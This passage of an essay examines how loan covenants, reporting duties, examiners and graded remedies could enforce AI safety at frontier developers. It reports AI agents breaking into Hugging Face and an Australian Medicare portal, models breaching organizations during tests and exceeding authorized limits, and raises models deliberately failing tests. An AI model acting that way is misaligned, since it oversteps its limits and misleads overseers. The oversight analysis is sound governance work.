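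Tests make mistakes, and dangerous models are presumably rarer than safe ones. Suppose Fernhill tests 20 models in a year and one really exceeds a threshold. If the test is right 90% of the time for both kinds of model, it will flag on average 0.9 dangerous models and 1.9 safe ones, so about two alarms in three will be false. If the contract requires a second, equally accurate test to agree, and the two tests' errors are independent, the averages fall to 0.81 dangerous models and 0.19 safe ones. About four alarms in five will then be correct, but the chance of missing the dangerous model rises from 10% to 19%. The errors may not be independent, especially if a model recognizes that it is being tested and deliberately does badly on both tests.

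A developer could also avoid the trigger by not testing. Arnold and Llerena make this point about reporting laws: if a duty arises only when a company assesses a risk, and nothing requires a thorough assessment, the company has a reason to skip it or do it badly. The contract can remove that advantage by forbidding the use of untested models:

> The Borrower must not release a model, or use it internally for more than 30 days, until two approved evaluators have tested it against the thresholds in Schedule 2. If both find that the model exceeds a threshold, the Borrower may use it only for safety testing until the Safety Examiner confirms that the matching safeguards work. Breaking either promise is an event of default.

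This clause comes closest to preventing harm, but it is also the most intrusive. Fernhill could lose weeks waiting for evaluators while its competitors released new models, and the thresholds in Schedule 2 would need the same update process as the framework.

### A regulator's order or fine

A lender could instead wait for a regulator to act before declaring a default. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to demand access to general-purpose models, require corrective measures and fine their developers. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with €50 billion of turnover, that is €1.5 billion.

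American state fines are far smaller. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation. New York will be able to fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including for failing to follow its own framework. If a loan agreement counted only fines above $10 million, no single violation of either state's law could trigger a default, however dangerous the conduct. A formal finding that the company broke the law would therefore be a better trigger than the size of the fine.

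Regulators are also slow, and a developer may replace a model before an investigation ends. California's attorney general announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, but that doesn't establish that the company did anything wrong. Governments don't always act to make AI safer. In early 2026 the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on military uses of Claude. A clause that treated every adverse government decision as a default could have penalized Anthropic for keeping a safeguard.

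> A default occurs if a public authority orders the Borrower to withdraw, restrict or stop training a model because of a risk to life, property or computer security, or finds that the Borrower broke an AI safety law. It becomes an event of default if, after 60 days, the order or finding is still in force and the Borrower has not complied with it or corrected the violation.

Under this wording, Fernhill would not lose its loan for withdrawing a model when a regulator told it to. A lender worried that the withdrawal would destroy Fernhill's revenue would need an ordinary financial covenant as well.

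### Failing to report or refusing an auditor

The lender can also leave the difficult judgments about safety to someone else and insist only on information:

> An event of default occurs if the Borrower fails to deliver a safety report that this agreement requires, or refuses the Safety Examiner the access that Schedule 3 grants, and does not correct the failure or refusal within ten days of the Lender's notice. An event of default occurs without notice if the Borrower knowingly delivers a materially false report.

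A court can easily establish whether a report arrived or an auditor got into the building. The clause also favors honest developers, since Fernhill can report terrible news without breaching it. But a lender may never learn about an incident that Fernhill kept quiet. Asking the government wouldn't help much, because California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public-records laws.

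A developer can also admit an auditor and still hide a great deal. OpenAI gave the research groups METR and Redwood Research access to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to study how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. If Schedule 3 had granted access on those terms, OpenAI would have complied fully even though nobody had examined what it knew in May.

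### How the clauses would have worked in 2026

If OpenAI and Anthropic had each signed a loan with all five clauses in January 2026, with the frameworks then in force attached, three events besides the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's policy rewrite would have tested the clauses.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached that level, and began a limited release two days later. In late September it shelved the planned release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests, according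 to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

| Event | Which clause applies, and when | Would it have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pause pledge | Framework clause. Default on 24 February, event of default on 26 March unless the examiner or lenders approve the change | Probably the most, since it comes before any harm. It depends on lenders being willing to refuse |
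| Anthropic's models breach three organizations | Incident clause. Default at the first breach, with five days to report from the date Anthropic discovers it | Partly. Too late for the first victim, but an outsider would check that Anthropic had fixed its tests |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Incident clause. Default in July, but no event of default if OpenAI reports in time and makes the corrections | Partly. The clause does not reach the warning signs in May |
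| Astra reaches the Critical level | Capability clause, but only if OpenAI uses the model before the examiner confirms the safeguards | Yes, by requiring an outside check before the September release |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | None, provided that OpenAI kept the model within the limits for safety testing | No need. OpenAI found a problem and held the model back |

If the state laws' definition had replaced the sample incident clause, the second and third events would probably not have been defaults. The first would not have been a default either if the framework clause had followed whichever version of the framework was current. No safety regulator had issued a public order or fine over any of the five events by early October, so the regulator clause would have had no effect.

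OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents on 20 July, according to its technical report, and disclosed it publicly the next day (OpenAI, 2026), well inside the five-day limit. Under the clause, its lenders could have insisted on the corrections but could not have demanded their money back. A harsher clause would have given OpenAI a strong reason to say nothing while Hugging Face, which had detected the intrusion itself, did not yet know whose agents were responsible.

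### Who decides

Someone still has to decide whether a clause applies. The financier could do it fastest. Some pollution covenants work this way, requiring only that the lender reasonably believe there has been a violation. But a bank knows little about AI models, and a hostile fund that bought the debt might declare a safety default whenever it was profitable to do so.

A court is more neutral but may take too long, since the Windstream dispute lasted more than a year. Judges would also need expert witnesses to explain what a capability test measures.

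An outside auditor can reach a decision in days or weeks if the contract makes the auditor's findings binding except in cases of fraud or obvious error. Companies already use accountants this way to settle the final price in mergers. The difficulty is ensuring that the auditor is independent. A loan agreement could adopt the EU code's definition of an independent external assessor almost unchanged. That definition excludes anyone who depends on the developer financially, operationally or through its management. An auditor that earned most of its income from Fernhill would not qualify, even if the bank had approved its appointment.

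For larger questions, the parties could use a panel. Since 2009, the credit derivatives market has relied on committees of banks and investment funds that vote on whether a borrower has defaulted. If fewer than 80% agree, the case goes to outside reviewers. In March 2012, on the same day that Greece announced it would force reluctant bondholders to take part in its debt restructuring, a committee ruled that the restructuring triggered payments. The committees are a better model for speed than for neutrality because their members often have money at stake in the outcome.

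Microsoft and OpenAI came closest to using a panel for AI. Under their earlier contract, Microsoft would have lost some of its rights if OpenAI's board decided that the company had built artificial general intelligence (AGI). Their October 2025 agreement required an independent expert panel to verify any AGI claim. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified one. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until then or until 2030, whichever came first.

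The two companies didn't publish who would sit on the panel or what evidence it would use, and OpenAI's definition of AGI has no agreed test. The panel seems to have soon lost its main role, because the companies revised their agreement again in April 2026 and OpenAI's revenue payments now reportedly run until 2030 whatever its technology achieves. They apparently preferred a date that nobody can dispute to a question that might have taken experts months to answer. No public record suggests that the panel ever ruled on a claim.

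Narrower questions in the contract would make a safety panel's job easier. Experts could decide within two weeks whether a model had entered another company's computers, or whether a safeguard had passed a named test. The financier would then choose whether to use its remedies, and a court would hear only disputes about what the contract meant.

The contract also has to protect the decision-maker from dismissal. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the deal gave an independent board authority over the brand's social mission. Variant recounts that this arrangement lasted 25 years, until a company spun out of Unilever decided the independent directors no longer qualified and removed them. If Fernhill could replace the Safety Examiner after an unwelcome finding, careful drafting elsewhere in the agreement would achieve very little.

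### What ordinary clauses may already cover

Most loan agreements already contain broad promises that could apply to some AI failures. *Lenders Beware* (2026), a law firm's note in the National Law Review, advises lenders to check whether the borrower's promise to comply with the law adequately covers AI regulation. It also suggests asking companies that depend on AI to maintain reasonable governance and risk controls, but says such terms are unlikely to become standard soon.

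A borrower's promise to comply with the law may cover more than lenders realize. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so a developer that violates its framework can also breach a loan covenant that never mentions AI. The disputed release of GPT-5.3-Codex could in theory have caused a default this way. But many of these covenants excuse violations that would not seriously harm the borrower's business, and a $1 million fine would hardly affect a company worth hundreds of billions. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what counts as violating a framework.

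Another common clause covers a material adverse effect, meaning a serious deterioration in the borrower's business or ability to pay. Such an effect can be an event of default or a reason for a bank to refuse further lending. The clause is broad enough to include an AI accident, but courts set a high standard for invoking it. In *Grupo Hotelero Urvasco v. Carey Value Added* (2013), an English court held that a lender must prove that the change significantly affects the borrower's ability to repay and is not temporary. The lender also can't rely on circumstances it knew about when it signed.

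American courts have been similarly cautious, mostly in disputes over mergers. *Akorn v. Fresenius* (2018) was the first case in which Delaware's Court of Chancery allowed a buyer to abandon a merger because of a material adverse effect. The case is unusually relevant because the target, a drug maker, had serious failures in the data it used to show regulators that its products were safe. The judge estimated that fixing them would cost about $900 million, or 21% of the company's value under the deal, and found this material. Courts apply no fixed percentage, but the same share of the $1.5 trillion at which Anthropic listed would be $315 billion.

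None of the 2026 incidents is known to have caused a loss close to that size. Even after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI was seeking money at a much higher valuation than in March. A lender would have struggled to convince a judge that the attack had ruined OpenAI's business. If a bank stops lending because it claims a material adverse effect and a court finds there was none, the bank has broken the contract and may owe damages.

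A more promising ordinary loan term is the statement of fact, which the borrower usually repeats each time it draws on a credit line. The National Law Review note suggests that lenders ask AI companies to state that they know of no misuse of their models. A materially false statement is normally a default, and the lender doesn't have to show that the misuse hurt the company's finances. But Fernhill could truthfully make the statement if it didn't know of any misuse, and it would be less likely to know if it monitored its models less closely.

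## Reporting and inspection rights for financiers

A company that monitors its AI models less closely has less to report. Lenders face the same problem with a borrower that neglects its accounts. Credit agreements address it by requiring the borrower to send information at set times, whether or not anything has gone wrong, and by allowing the lender to visit and inspect.

### What a bank already receives

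Besides the finance chief's quarterly certificate, Fernhill must give its bank prompt notice of any default, often within a few business days after a senior officer learns of it. The bank may also visit Fernhill's offices, read its books and question its managers and accountants. Before a default, it usually has to give reasonable notice and may come only once or twice a year. After an event of default, it can usually come as often as it likes, at Fernhill's expense. Fernhill must also send the bank copies of its securities filings and often any serious correspondence with other regulators.

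Financiers relying on these terms would miss a lot at an AI developer. The duty to give notice often depends on what a few named executives know, so an engineer could know about a break-in for weeks before the notice period began. Inspection clauses also commonly let the borrower withhold trade secrets, legally privileged documents and anything it has agreed with others to keep confidential. A developer could argue that those exceptions cover most of its safety records.

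### Safety versions of the same terms

The sample incident clause gave Fernhill five days to tell its lender about a serious incident. A fuller notice clause could read:

> The Borrower must notify the Lender and the Safety Examiner within five days after any manager, or any member of its safety or security staff, learns facts that make a safety incident reasonably likely. If the Borrower reports to a regulator sooner, it must notify the Lender and the Safety Examiner at the same time. It must send them the facts it has, update those facts every four weeks, and deliver a final report within 60 days after correcting the cause.

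The schedule for updates comes from the European Commission's code of practice. The agreement should define a safety incident by what happened, regardless of what the company calls it. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI said it had not disclosed its agents' takeover of a German wiki because the takeover didn't amount to a security incident. The duty to report can also cover near misses, which the default clause leaves out.

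Test results need to arrive before a release, while someone can still object:

> At least ten business days before releasing a model, the Borrower must give the Safety Examiner the complete results of its dangerous-capability tests, including those from any test it stopped early or repeated.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, but lets them wait until the day of release. They may redact trade secrets and security details if they keep the full version for five years. New York has a similar rule, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A loan agreement could give the examiner the right to read the unredacted version.

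For changes to the safety framework, the lender also needs earlier notice than the public gets:

> The Borrower must send the Safety Examiner any proposed change to its safety framework, with reasons, at least 30 days before the change takes effect.

Suppose Fernhill drops a safeguard on 15 June and starts training a model without it on 1 July. California law would let Fernhill wait until 15 July to publish the change. Under the sample clause, Fernhill would have had to tell the examiner by 16 May.

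The last clause replaces the bank's visit to the accounts department:

> Twice a year, and at any time after an incident notice, the Safety Examiner may read the Borrower's test records, incident logs and internal safety reports, and may interview staff without a manager present. The Borrower must not punish anyone for answering the Examiner's questions.

The promise not to punish staff matters because SB 53 protects employees who take serious concerns to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but does not mention lenders or their advisers.

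Fernhill could also promise its lender copies of what it sends to safety regulators. Large developers must give California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months, which matches the schedule of a bank's quarterly certificate. The public-records exemption also covers these summaries, but it doesn't stop a developer from giving its bank a copy. The state's own publications would not help the lender much, because the text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack provides for annual reports on incidents from 2027, with the information anonymized and combined.

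### How quickly regulators must hear

The legal deadlines differ in length and in the event that starts them. *Section 1422 Reporting* (New York State Senate, 2026), part of the RAISE Act, sets New York's deadlines.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services |
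| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has | 72 hours | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Discovering that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| EU code | Learning that a model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
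| EU code | The same, for a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | The same |
| EU code | The same, for a death | 10 days | The same |
| EU code | The same, for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | The same |

New York's reporting period can start before the company has finished investigating, and the EU code covers incidents in which the developer only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved. The sample clause follows both. Its five-day limit matches the code's deadline for reporting a cybersecurity breach, so a developer that had signed the code would already need a system that can meet it.

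### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and opened non-public files. The agent was running without the usual safeguards of a public model. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, and on 10 September OpenAI emailed the agency that runs the portal. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

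If OpenAI had owed its lenders notice of such incidents, the date would have depended on the clause:

| Date in 2026 | Event or deadline | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | Agent opens non-public files | 0 |
| 23 June | Five-day notice, counted from the breach itself | 5 |
| 12 August | Latest date by which OpenAI's security team knew | 55 |
| 15 August | 72-hour notice, counted from knowledge | 58 |
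| 17 August | Five-day notice, counted from knowledge | 60 |
| 27 August | 15-day notice, counted from knowledge | 70 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the Australian agency | 84 |

Any deadline counted from when OpenAI knew would have fallen at least two weeks before the email. The clause should also require the developer to warn the affected organization no later than it tells the lender.

None of these deadlines would have shortened the first 55 days, because OpenAI found the breach only when it searched back through billions of agent runs after the Hugging Face attack. Running the deadlines from the date of the breach would not have helped either, because OpenAI would have been in default on 23 June for failing to report a breach it did not know about.

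A lender can instead require the developer to search its own logs and report the results. Fernhill's head of safety could sign a part of the quarterly certificate confirming that staff had searched for listed warning signs, such as unexpected connections to outside computers, and describing what they found. If OpenAI had owed such a certificate 45 days after the quarter ending 30 June, it would have been due on 14 August. The security team knew about the breach by then, so an honest certificate would have included it.

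But a certificate is only as reliable as the search behind it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A superficial search in August could have produced a certificate reporting no problems, signed in good faith.

OpenAI's email then went to a public inbox for security tips, where nobody saw it for almost 36 hours. Loan agreements avoid this by naming the address for notices and stating when a notice counts as received.

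OpenAI published its own disclosure policy on 16 September. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes targets of six business days for cases that are ready to publish and 12 for those needing a minor investigation, with no fixed timetable for complex ones. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, cases that affect a third party go on the slow track. This may explain why the six reports published that day did not include the Medicare breach. Disclosure is therefore slowest for break-ins at other organizations, which a lender would particularly want to know about.

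OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, has since apologized to an Australian parliamentary inquiry. He said on 6 October that the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He also said OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and would support mandatory reporting of breaches. If OpenAI notifies them that quickly, a five-day clause would add little to its work and would mainly give someone outside the company a remedy if OpenAI was late again.

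### Who could check the reports

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. Evaluators with that access should be able to follow training and incidents as they happen, whereas a visiting auditor mostly sees records afterward. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, however, that outsiders at most laboratories can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything.

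The evaluators are committed to the developer and perhaps the public, not to the developer's lenders. A loan agreement could require Fernhill to let its embedded evaluators answer factual questions from the Safety Examiner, such as whether a test took place and whether they saw the full results. The evaluators' warnings, like near misses, should not count as defaults.

State laws will also provide some checks. Illinois's SB 315 will require outside audits of large developers from 2028. Those audits serve the state's purposes, so a lender would need a clause entitling it to the auditor's report. A five-year loan signed now would also run for more than a year before the requirement began. New York lawmakers dropped third-party audits from the final RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. California's auditor registry could help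 Fernhill and its bank find a Safety Examiner they both accept, but the loan agreement would have to entitle the examiner to see the developer's test records and tell the lender about them, because registration grants neither right.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, signed a White House accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and can't be enforced in court. If its auditors report to the board committee, as financial auditors do to an audit committee, lenders will learn only what the company passes on. A lender could instead write the accord's commitments into a loan covenant and add a right to see the auditor's conclusions, terms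 that a company would find awkward to refuse after signing the accord in public.

### Reasons to keep lenders in the dark

Developers have some good reasons not to tell financiers everything. At a listed company such as Anthropic or SpaceX, news of a serious incident could move the share price. American securities rules generally stop a company from giving such news to selected investors before the public, unless those investors agree to keep it confidential. Banks already separate the staff who receive borrowers' confidential information from those who trade. The agreement should let a fund decline the reports if it wants to stay free to trade.

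Sharing detailed findings can also create a security risk. If 20 banks receive a description of an unfixed security flaw, a thief could steal it from any of them. The full report should therefore go only to the examiner, and the banks should learn the date, the severity and whether the company has corrected the problem. Victims may also want secrecy. Information Age reports that the Australian agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. A clause could let the developer withhold a victim's name for a limited time, but not the fact that an incident occurred.

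Legal privilege is a harder problem, because a company that shares its lawyers' advice with a lender may lose the right to withhold that advice from people who sue it. Limiting the reports to facts, such as dates, test results and the systems involved, protects the advice, but the company may still have to hand over the reports. In *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation* (2020), a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, partly because the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway. The same argument could be made about a report required by a loan agreement, so Fernhill's lawyers would want every incident report to be as short as possible.

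Lenders also know little about AI, so a loan officer who received 200 pages of test results could not tell a reassuring result from an alarming one. A trusted intermediary, such as the Safety Examiner, could read the results and tell the lenders only whether the company had passed or failed, which would also keep most of the sensitive detail from them. Lenders would still receive inside information, since news that Anthropic's next model had failed could move the share price by itself. The examiner also needs a third answer, "unable to decide", for cases in which the developer withheld records. Otherwise it would have to pass a company it couldn't properly examine, or fail one that might be safe.

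Such intermediaries could eventually have official backing. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that governments authorize and oversee private bodies that certify developers. A developer that opted in would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse its models. Lenders could use the certificate much as ship lenders use one from a classification society. But the protection from lawsuits would make misuse less expensive for the developer, so its lenders would have less reason to worry about misuse.

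Some evidence from nuclear power suggests that disclosure can help a borrower. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Decker and Rauhut on documentation that satisfies outsiders while protecting sensitive information. The judges, lawyers and insurers whom Decker and Rauhut consulted confirmed that such documentation could reduce an operator's liability and improve its access to insurance and finance. This is expert opinion, not a measurement of nuclear operators' borrowing costs, but it gives a developer a self-interested reason to agree to an examiner.

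### What Anthropic's lenders were allowed to see

Anthropic has been able to borrow while disclosing less. In June 2026 Semafor reported that the company had resisted giving financial information to lenders considering the part of its chip financing that Broadcom did not guarantee. These lenders would depend on Anthropic itself for repayment, and such disclosure is standard in lending. Some turned the deal down because they lacked detailed figures, according to unnamed people familiar with it. Anthropic did not comment.

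The financing went ahead anyway. Anthropic had just filed confidentially for its share sale and may have wanted to limit who saw its accounts before the public did, though companies usually use a confidentiality agreement for that. The simpler explanation is that Anthropic had enough willing lenders without those who insisted on seeing the figures.

Investors can now read Anthropic's accounts in its public filings, but its full test results and incident logs remain private. A lender that couldn't get revenue figures in June would have had little chance of getting these records, and Anthropic has since raised over $100 billion. Lenders would probably do better to start by asking for copies of the reports Anthropic already has to prepare for regulators, which it could send with almost no extra work.

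## What should follow a safety default, and whether investors would enforce it

Suppose Fernhill's bank receives a report that one of the company's models has broken into another firm's computers. Fernhill then misses the deadline for corrections, which turns the default into an event of default. An ordinary loan agreement would let the bank demand repayment of the whole $500 million. That could destroy the company over a problem it might fix in a month, and a bank that thought the demand excessive might do nothing.

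### Remedies in order of force

The agreement could attach a remedy to each kind of safety default and let the bank go further only if Fernhill failed to fix the problem:

| Remedy | Safety default that would lead to it | Effect on Fernhill |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and a repair plan | It weakens its safety framework without approval, or sends a safety report late | Must restore the safeguard or send the report |
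| Outside review | A model enters another company's computers, and Fernhill reports this on time | Pays the Safety Examiner to find the cause and list corrections |
| Higher interest rate | It misses a deadline for those corrections | Owes $10 million more a year |
| Halt to new lending | It uses a model above a danger threshold without confirmed safeguards | Cannot borrow more until the safeguards pass |
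| Board observer | It has a second serious incident within a year | An outsider attends board meetings and reads the papers |
| Contingent board seat | It knowingly sends a false report, or keeps refusing the Examiner access | An outsider joins the board and votes |
| Acceleration | It keeps running a model that a public authority has ordered it to withdraw | Must repay $500 million at once |

The bank could ask for a repair plan or an outside review during the cure period. The other remedies would need an event of default. A clause could set the order:

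> After a safety default, the Lender may use only the remedy that Schedule 4 lists for that default. If the Borrower misses a deadline that the Safety Examiner has set, the Lender may use the next remedy in the Schedule. The Lender may accelerate the loan only if the Borrower is still running a model in breach of a public authority's order.

The interest increase is two percentage points because the much smaller adjustments in sustainability-linked loans seem to have little effect. But if the bank kept the extra interest, it would profit from the default and Fernhill would have less to spend on repairs, so the money could go into a locked account instead. Fernhill would get it back if the Examiner confirmed the repairs by a set date. Otherwise, the bank would get it.

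A halt to new lending has no effect on a company that doesn't need to borrow. Fernhill has already drawn its whole loan, and Anthropic has drawn very little of its credit line. A halt would be much stronger in a chip financing such as Big Sky, where lenders release the money in stages as the equipment arrives. If they withheld the next payment, the developer would get its new chips later, which would slow its work on more powerful models without taking away the computers it already used.

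A board observer can find out whether managers are taking the repairs seriously. A voting seat becomes more useful once the managers have lied or shut the Examiner out, because the lender can no longer rely on what they tell it. The lender should pick the new director from a list of independent experts agreed in advance, since a lender that starts running its borrower risks being sued.

Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this kind of advance planning with stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices move by a preset amount so that nobody has to make the decision in a panic. They also argue that a power to stop something is unproven until someone has used or tested it. Fernhill's agreement could therefore require a yearly drill in which the Examiner watches the company shut down a model.

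### How a demand for repayment could make a developer less safe

Fernhill has $170 million, so it could not repay the $500 million if the bank demanded it. Its managers would spend the following weeks looking for cash. They could release a model before finishing its tests, accept a customer they had turned away, or dismiss safety researchers. The company would still need to monitor the models already on the market and guard the weights. Workplace safety got worse at companies that broke loan covenants, and a developer short of money could neglect safety in a similar way.

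A cross-default clause in Fernhill's chip lease might also let the chip owner act as soon as the bank declared a safety default, even if the bank wanted only an outside review. Fernhill should get the chip owner to agree that a safety default on the loan counts as a default under the lease only if the bank demands early repayment.

Acceleration makes sense when a developer is using the lender's money to continue something dangerous and has ignored everyone who told it to stop. Even then, the agreement should set aside a reserve that the company must spend on monitoring and security before it repays the bank. If these cost Fernhill $5 million a month, a $30 million reserve would cover six months. The bank would probably charge a little more for the loan in return.

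### When a safety pause causes a default

A developer can also default because it did the safe thing. Suppose Fernhill has $240 million in cash, $60 million in monthly revenue and $55 million in monthly costs, mostly rent for chips. It discovers that one of its models can carry out serious cyberattacks and stops selling it. Its revenue halves, so it now loses $25 million a month. After two months it has $190 million, which breaks its promise to keep $200 million. If it had kept selling the model, it would have stayed within its covenants.

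Anthropic's fixed costs are much larger. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the company raised its total commitments from $895.4 billion to $900.9 billion on 10 November 2026. The amount due in the year to September 2027 was $70.7 billion, or almost $6 billion a month.

Anthropic would still owe much of this money if it paused. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* describes an earlier, confidential version of the prospectus, in which the company expected to spend at least $518 billion with six partners over a decade. It could not cancel about 80% of that sum, or would owe it regardless of use. These were the largest contracts:

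| Supplier | Commitment | If Anthropic needs less computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom-related leases | $161.2 billion | Neither side can cancel except after a default |
| Google | $111.1 billion | Anthropic pays the difference between its actual spending and the commitment |
| Amazon | $110 billion | Similar terms |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | Anthropic can cancel only if Microsoft commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it |
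| xAI | Up to $84.5 billion | Anthropic can cancel most of it with 90 days' notice |

The first four add up to $413.7 billion, or 80% of $518 billion. The later total includes other contracts, so the same percentage may not apply to it. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, Anthropic raised the Google figure to about $114.5 billion and the Microsoft figure to $44.9 billion in its public filing of 26 October, and repeated that it must pay for many portions of its agreements whether or not it uses them.

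Suppliers sometimes accept more flexible terms, as in the xAI contract. Under the version SpaceX disclosed in May, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 and either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Leaving would cost Anthropic about $3.75 billion in fees during the notice period. It would also lose chips that it might want back after the pause, and SpaceX can leave on the same terms.

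The cost of a pause depends on which work stops. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic spent less than a third of its computing bill for the first half of 2026 on serving customers, and most of the rest on training and research. The company also said it lacked the computing power to meet customer demand. If it stopped training for a few weeks, it could probably earn money from some of the idle chips. Anthropic has already delayed the first stage of training a new flagship model for more than a month while it improved its protection against theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. No default is known to have followed.

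A long pause would be much harder to afford. Models less than six months old brought in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, so customers might leave if the company stopped releasing new models. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost about $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. That comes to $68 billion over a year, so the company has to keep growing to pay for the computing it has ordered.

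A fall in revenue could also trigger the higher interest rate on Anthropic's notes to Broadcom. UA.News reports that Google and AMD tie part of their funding to Anthropic's lease obligations or to their equipment coming into service. A safety delay at a data centre could therefore hold up that money.

### A clause that protects a pause

A loan agreement could give Fernhill some room:

> A safety pause is a period in which the Borrower stops training, using or selling a model to prevent serious harm. It begins when the Borrower notifies the Lender and ends after 14 days unless the Safety Examiner confirms that the risk is credible or a public authority has ordered the Borrower to stop. For up to 180 days of safety pauses in any year, the minimum cash balance is $120 million, and every deadline for revenue or a product release is extended by the length of the pause. The Lender may not treat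 a safety pause, or any resulting loss of revenue, as a default or a material adverse effect. The Borrower must still make every payment on time and may not pay dividends or buy back shares during a safety pause.

If it lost $25 million a month, Fernhill could keep its model off the market for nearly five months before its cash fell below the lower limit. Requiring the Examiner's confirmation stops a company from passing off a slump in sales as a safety pause. The ban on dividends keeps shareholders from taking cash out while the bank has less protection.

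The clause covers government orders because a developer may have no choice but to obey them, and without the clause it could lose its loan for doing so. In June 2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) drew investors' attention to the government's power to shut the company down.

The clause binds only the bank. Fernhill would need similar terms from its cloud provider and the owner of its chips, which have debts of their own. A supplier might agree to postpone payments without forgiving them. If Fernhill had to spend $120 million a year on cloud services and paused for three months, it could pay the missed $30 million at the end of the contract, with interest.

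Anthropic has reasons to ask for such terms. In June it wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause frontier development, as R&D World reported, and Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in September. But Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the company won't slow down on its own, though it will let in outside evaluators. If all the large developers agreed to slow down, they would still owe rent on the chips they had ordered, and each would have a strong financial reason to be the first to speed up again.

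### Why a bank would probably grant a waiver

The figures in this example are invented. Fernhill has grown and now owes its bank $9 billion. It has released a powerful model without the safeguards it promised. The bank can cut off credit until Fernhill withdraws the model, or grant a waiver.

Cutting off credit would cost Fernhill revenue and raise the chance that it fails to repay by 4 percentage points. If Fernhill doesn't repay, the bank recovers half its money. Withdrawing the model would cut the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. A catastrophe would wipe out the whole loan and cost society $1 trillion.

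| | Calculation | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the bank of enforcing | 4% × 50% × $9 billion | $180 million |
| Gain to the bank from a lower risk of catastrophe | 0.1% × $9 billion | $9 million |
| Gain to society from the same change | 0.1% × $1 trillion | $1 billion |

The bank would lose $171 million on average by enforcing, so it grants a waiver and perhaps charges a fee. Society would have been about $820 million better off if the bank had enforced, before counting losses to Fernhill's shareholders, staff and customers.

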